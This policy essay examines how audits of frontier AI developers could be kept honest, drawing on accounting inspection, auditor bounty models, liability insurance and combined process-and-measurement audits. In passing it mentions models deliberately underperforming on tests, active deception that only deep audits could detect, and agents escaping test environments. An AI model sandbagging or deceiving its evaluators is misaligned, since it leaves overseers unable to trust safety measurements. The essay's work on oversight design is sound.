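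A developer can still offer an auditor other favours, such as a job or early access to a new model. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. With so few specialists in the field, a two-year ban could exclude many of the people who know how a frontier developer works. A ban limited to the person's former employer would exclude fewer. The official who assigns auditors also becomes a target for lobbying, but a public lottery among the qualified firms would leave that official little to decide.

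### Inspecting the auditors

After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee and inspect the auditors of listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

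The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to judge whether the auditor collected enough evidence. They don't audit the client again, so an inspection is close to a process-only audit of the auditor.

PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four biggest firms, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. The rates for all audits are probably lower, because the PCAOB picks many audits for their risk. An opinion can also be correct even if the auditor didn't have enough evidence for it.

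Studies suggest that PCAOB inspections make auditors stricter. Some governments, including China's for many years, kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of US-listed foreign companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) finds that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomized experiment, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

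Inspections deter less if auditors know in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees. They then reviewed the papers for those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this. AI auditors and their inspectors would come from an even smaller group, so leaks are a serious risk. But if auditors examine only ten frontier models a year, an inspector can review every audit, so there is no list of targets to leak.

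Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how thoroughly an auditor has looked.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Now |
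| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings; unredacted safety arguments; decision records; staff in several departments | By mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | All models in full; anything else that raises concern | Not yet |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet |

Under one proposal, frontier developers would start with the first level of audit, and the most advanced ones would soon move up to the second. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to uncover fraud by the developer.

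The levels would give an inspector facts to check. If an auditor claims to have rerun some of the developer's tests and interviewed staff in four departments, the inspector can ask for the test logs and interview notes. This is useful for process-only audits, where two honest people should agree on whether an interview took place even if they may disagree about the verdict. The levels don't measure the auditor's honesty, though, and a developer could still look for the most lenient auditor offering the second level.

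Inspectors can check a metric-based audit more thoroughly by repeating the measurement, if the developer keeps an exact copy of the version the auditor tested. The engineers who ran the backchecks in Gujarat could work independently because they served a different market. Because there are few qualified AI auditors, the inspectors would probably have to come from government laboratories or from universities that take no money from developers. If rival auditors checked one another, each could go easy on the others and hope for the same treatment.

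### Paying auditors for what they find

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a model in which a government tries to make auditors stricter by paying them for each violation they catch, and this backfires. Auditors first decide whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies then decide how safely to behave. Some companies behave safely only if they can see that their auditor is good. A good auditor therefore finds no violations at these companies and earns no bounty. A careless auditor also catches nothing, but it saves the money that good methods would have cost.

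Suppose a careful auditor loses $1 million on each audit because its methods are expensive, while a careless one breaks even. The government offers $1.2 million. The table shows what each auditor earns from a company that is safe only when its auditor is careful.

| Government's rule | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for violations caught | −$1 million | $0 |
| Pay every auditor, but take the money back if it missed a violation | $0.2 million | $0 |

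Under the first rule, auditors learn to be careless and companies stay unsafe. Under the second, auditors benefit from being careful even when there is nothing to find. The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), adds that bounties would tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. In its simulations, making 20 percent of the payment a bounty was enough to undo the benefits of the second rule. Bova et al. also warn that a rating system could act as a bounty if auditors earned trust mainly by exposing companies.

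The bonuses in Gujarat avoided this problem because an auditor earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one. Calculating them required a number to compare with the backcheck, so they suit metric-based audits better than process-only ones, where nobody can calculate how far an auditor's reading of "substantially complied" was from the correct one.

The model assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed a violation. If it finds out only with probability *q*, the careful auditor earns more than the careless one only if

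*q* × (*g* + *F*) > *k*

where *g* is the payment, *F* is any fine on top of losing it, and *k* is the extra cost of being careful. With *k* at $1 million and no fine, a payment of $1.2 million works only if the government finds at least 83 percent of the missed violations. If it backchecks one audit in five, it must pay at least $5 million per audit, or keep the payment at $1.2 million and add a fine of $3.8 million.

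An agency that repeats every metric-based audit can therefore use modest payments. It would have much more trouble with process-only audits, since it might not learn until after a disaster that an auditor had overlooked a weak threat model. Large fines aren't a good substitute. Bova et al. expect careful auditors to leave the market if they too could be fined heavily. For process-only audits, the agency could limit fines to provable falsehoods, such as an invented interview.

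A small market causes further problems. Most of the simulations had 50 companies and 50 auditors, and the incentives worked less well with about ten companies. Reducing the number of auditors to about ten made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors. Bova et al. think that if it were included, having fewer auditors might weaken the incentives. The threat to withdraw a licence is also weaker if only three firms have one, because suspending any of them could leave developers without a legal audit. A regulator could instead fine the firm, or suspend the lead auditor and let the rest of the firm continue.

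### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Insurance might motivate assessors to be strict without relying on officials to find their mistakes. In the essay from the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an independent firm to do it. If the assessment missed a danger, the insurer would have to pay the resulting claims, and if the insurer charged too much, it would lose the client. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay, which they could do without judging a model's safety.

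This would work with both kinds of audit. An insurer could use a refusal rate to set the premium and a review of the developer's security to set conditions. It would have little reason to misuse its discretion as long as its own money was at risk.

The main objection is that no insurer can cover the largest losses. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the policy covers up to $5 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the insurer's expected payout by only $2.5 million, so the insurer wouldn't insist on it.

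Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such risks and suggests several remedies. The law could require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. It could also make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. Courts could award extra damages after a near miss. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, reduce catastrophic risks too. That is plausible for theft and for AI agents that escape their test environments, which can cause losses of any size. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because there may be no smaller claims beforehand to alert the insurer.

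Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about how insurers handle rare disasters. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. Their estimate was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in every 20,000. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but also describes how insurance can go wrong. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have proved negligence.

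Insurers don't yet seem eager to take on this role. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the controls those clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. Insurers therefore need reliable auditors, and would compete with everyone else for the same few specialists.

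One way to share those specialists is through a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. Trout thinks AI developers could form one and that it would fund safety research and watch its members closely. Like the Joint Commission, it would have its clients on its board, but its members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected properly. For losses too large for any private insurer, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers according to their risk, but acknowledged that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

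### Combining the two kinds of audit

All these rules are easier to enforce when an audit produces something a second person can check. A combined audit can provide this without relying on a score alone. The auditor reviews the process to learn how the developer or tester produced a measurement, and takes measurements to check whether the process works.

In the biology example, suppose an auditor reports that a model complied with eight of the 2,000 dangerous requests, well within the 1 percent limit. A backchecker reruns a random 400 of them on the released model, and it complies with six. If the reported rate of 0.4 percent were right, the backchecker would expect one or two, and would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing six or more. The rerun shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, which the release records may do. For example, they may show that the version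 the auditor tested had a filter that an engineer later removed to make the product faster.

The process review can also catch problems that a rerun would miss. If the developer submitted five versions and reported only the best, or trained the model on leaked questions, the backchecker might get the same good score as the auditor. Reviewers could find evidence of both in training logs and submission records. At their second assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming in tests, and check that the model they examined was the one customers use.

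Measurements can also show whether a developer's procedures work. A developer might promise in its safety framework that staff will review any conversation in which a user seeks help with a pathogen. A process-only auditor can read the policy and look at past reviews. A combined auditor can also send 100 such requests from ordinary accounts and count how many reach a reviewer. If only 60 do, the procedure isn't working, even if the records of those 60 reviews are perfect.

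The auditor still has discretion, because someone has to decide which procedures to test and how. But a regulator can limit the process part of the audit to questions with factual answers. For the biology test, the auditor could report whether the tested and released versions were identical, how many versions the developer had submitted, who graded the answers and whether anyone had seen the questions in advance. A second auditor should reach the same answers. The auditor could give broader opinions separately, such as whether the threat model covers enough kinds of attacker, with reasons but without affecting the pass or fail result.

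The process part would require few extra staff, since the estimates that Stein and colleagues collected suggest that reviewing a developer's risk management takes far fewer people than attacking the model. If there are too few auditors to do both for every developer, a small team could review every developer's records and direct the testers to the models with the weakest records. A government laboratory could run the tests, so that an auditor who was lenient about the records could not also raise the test score.
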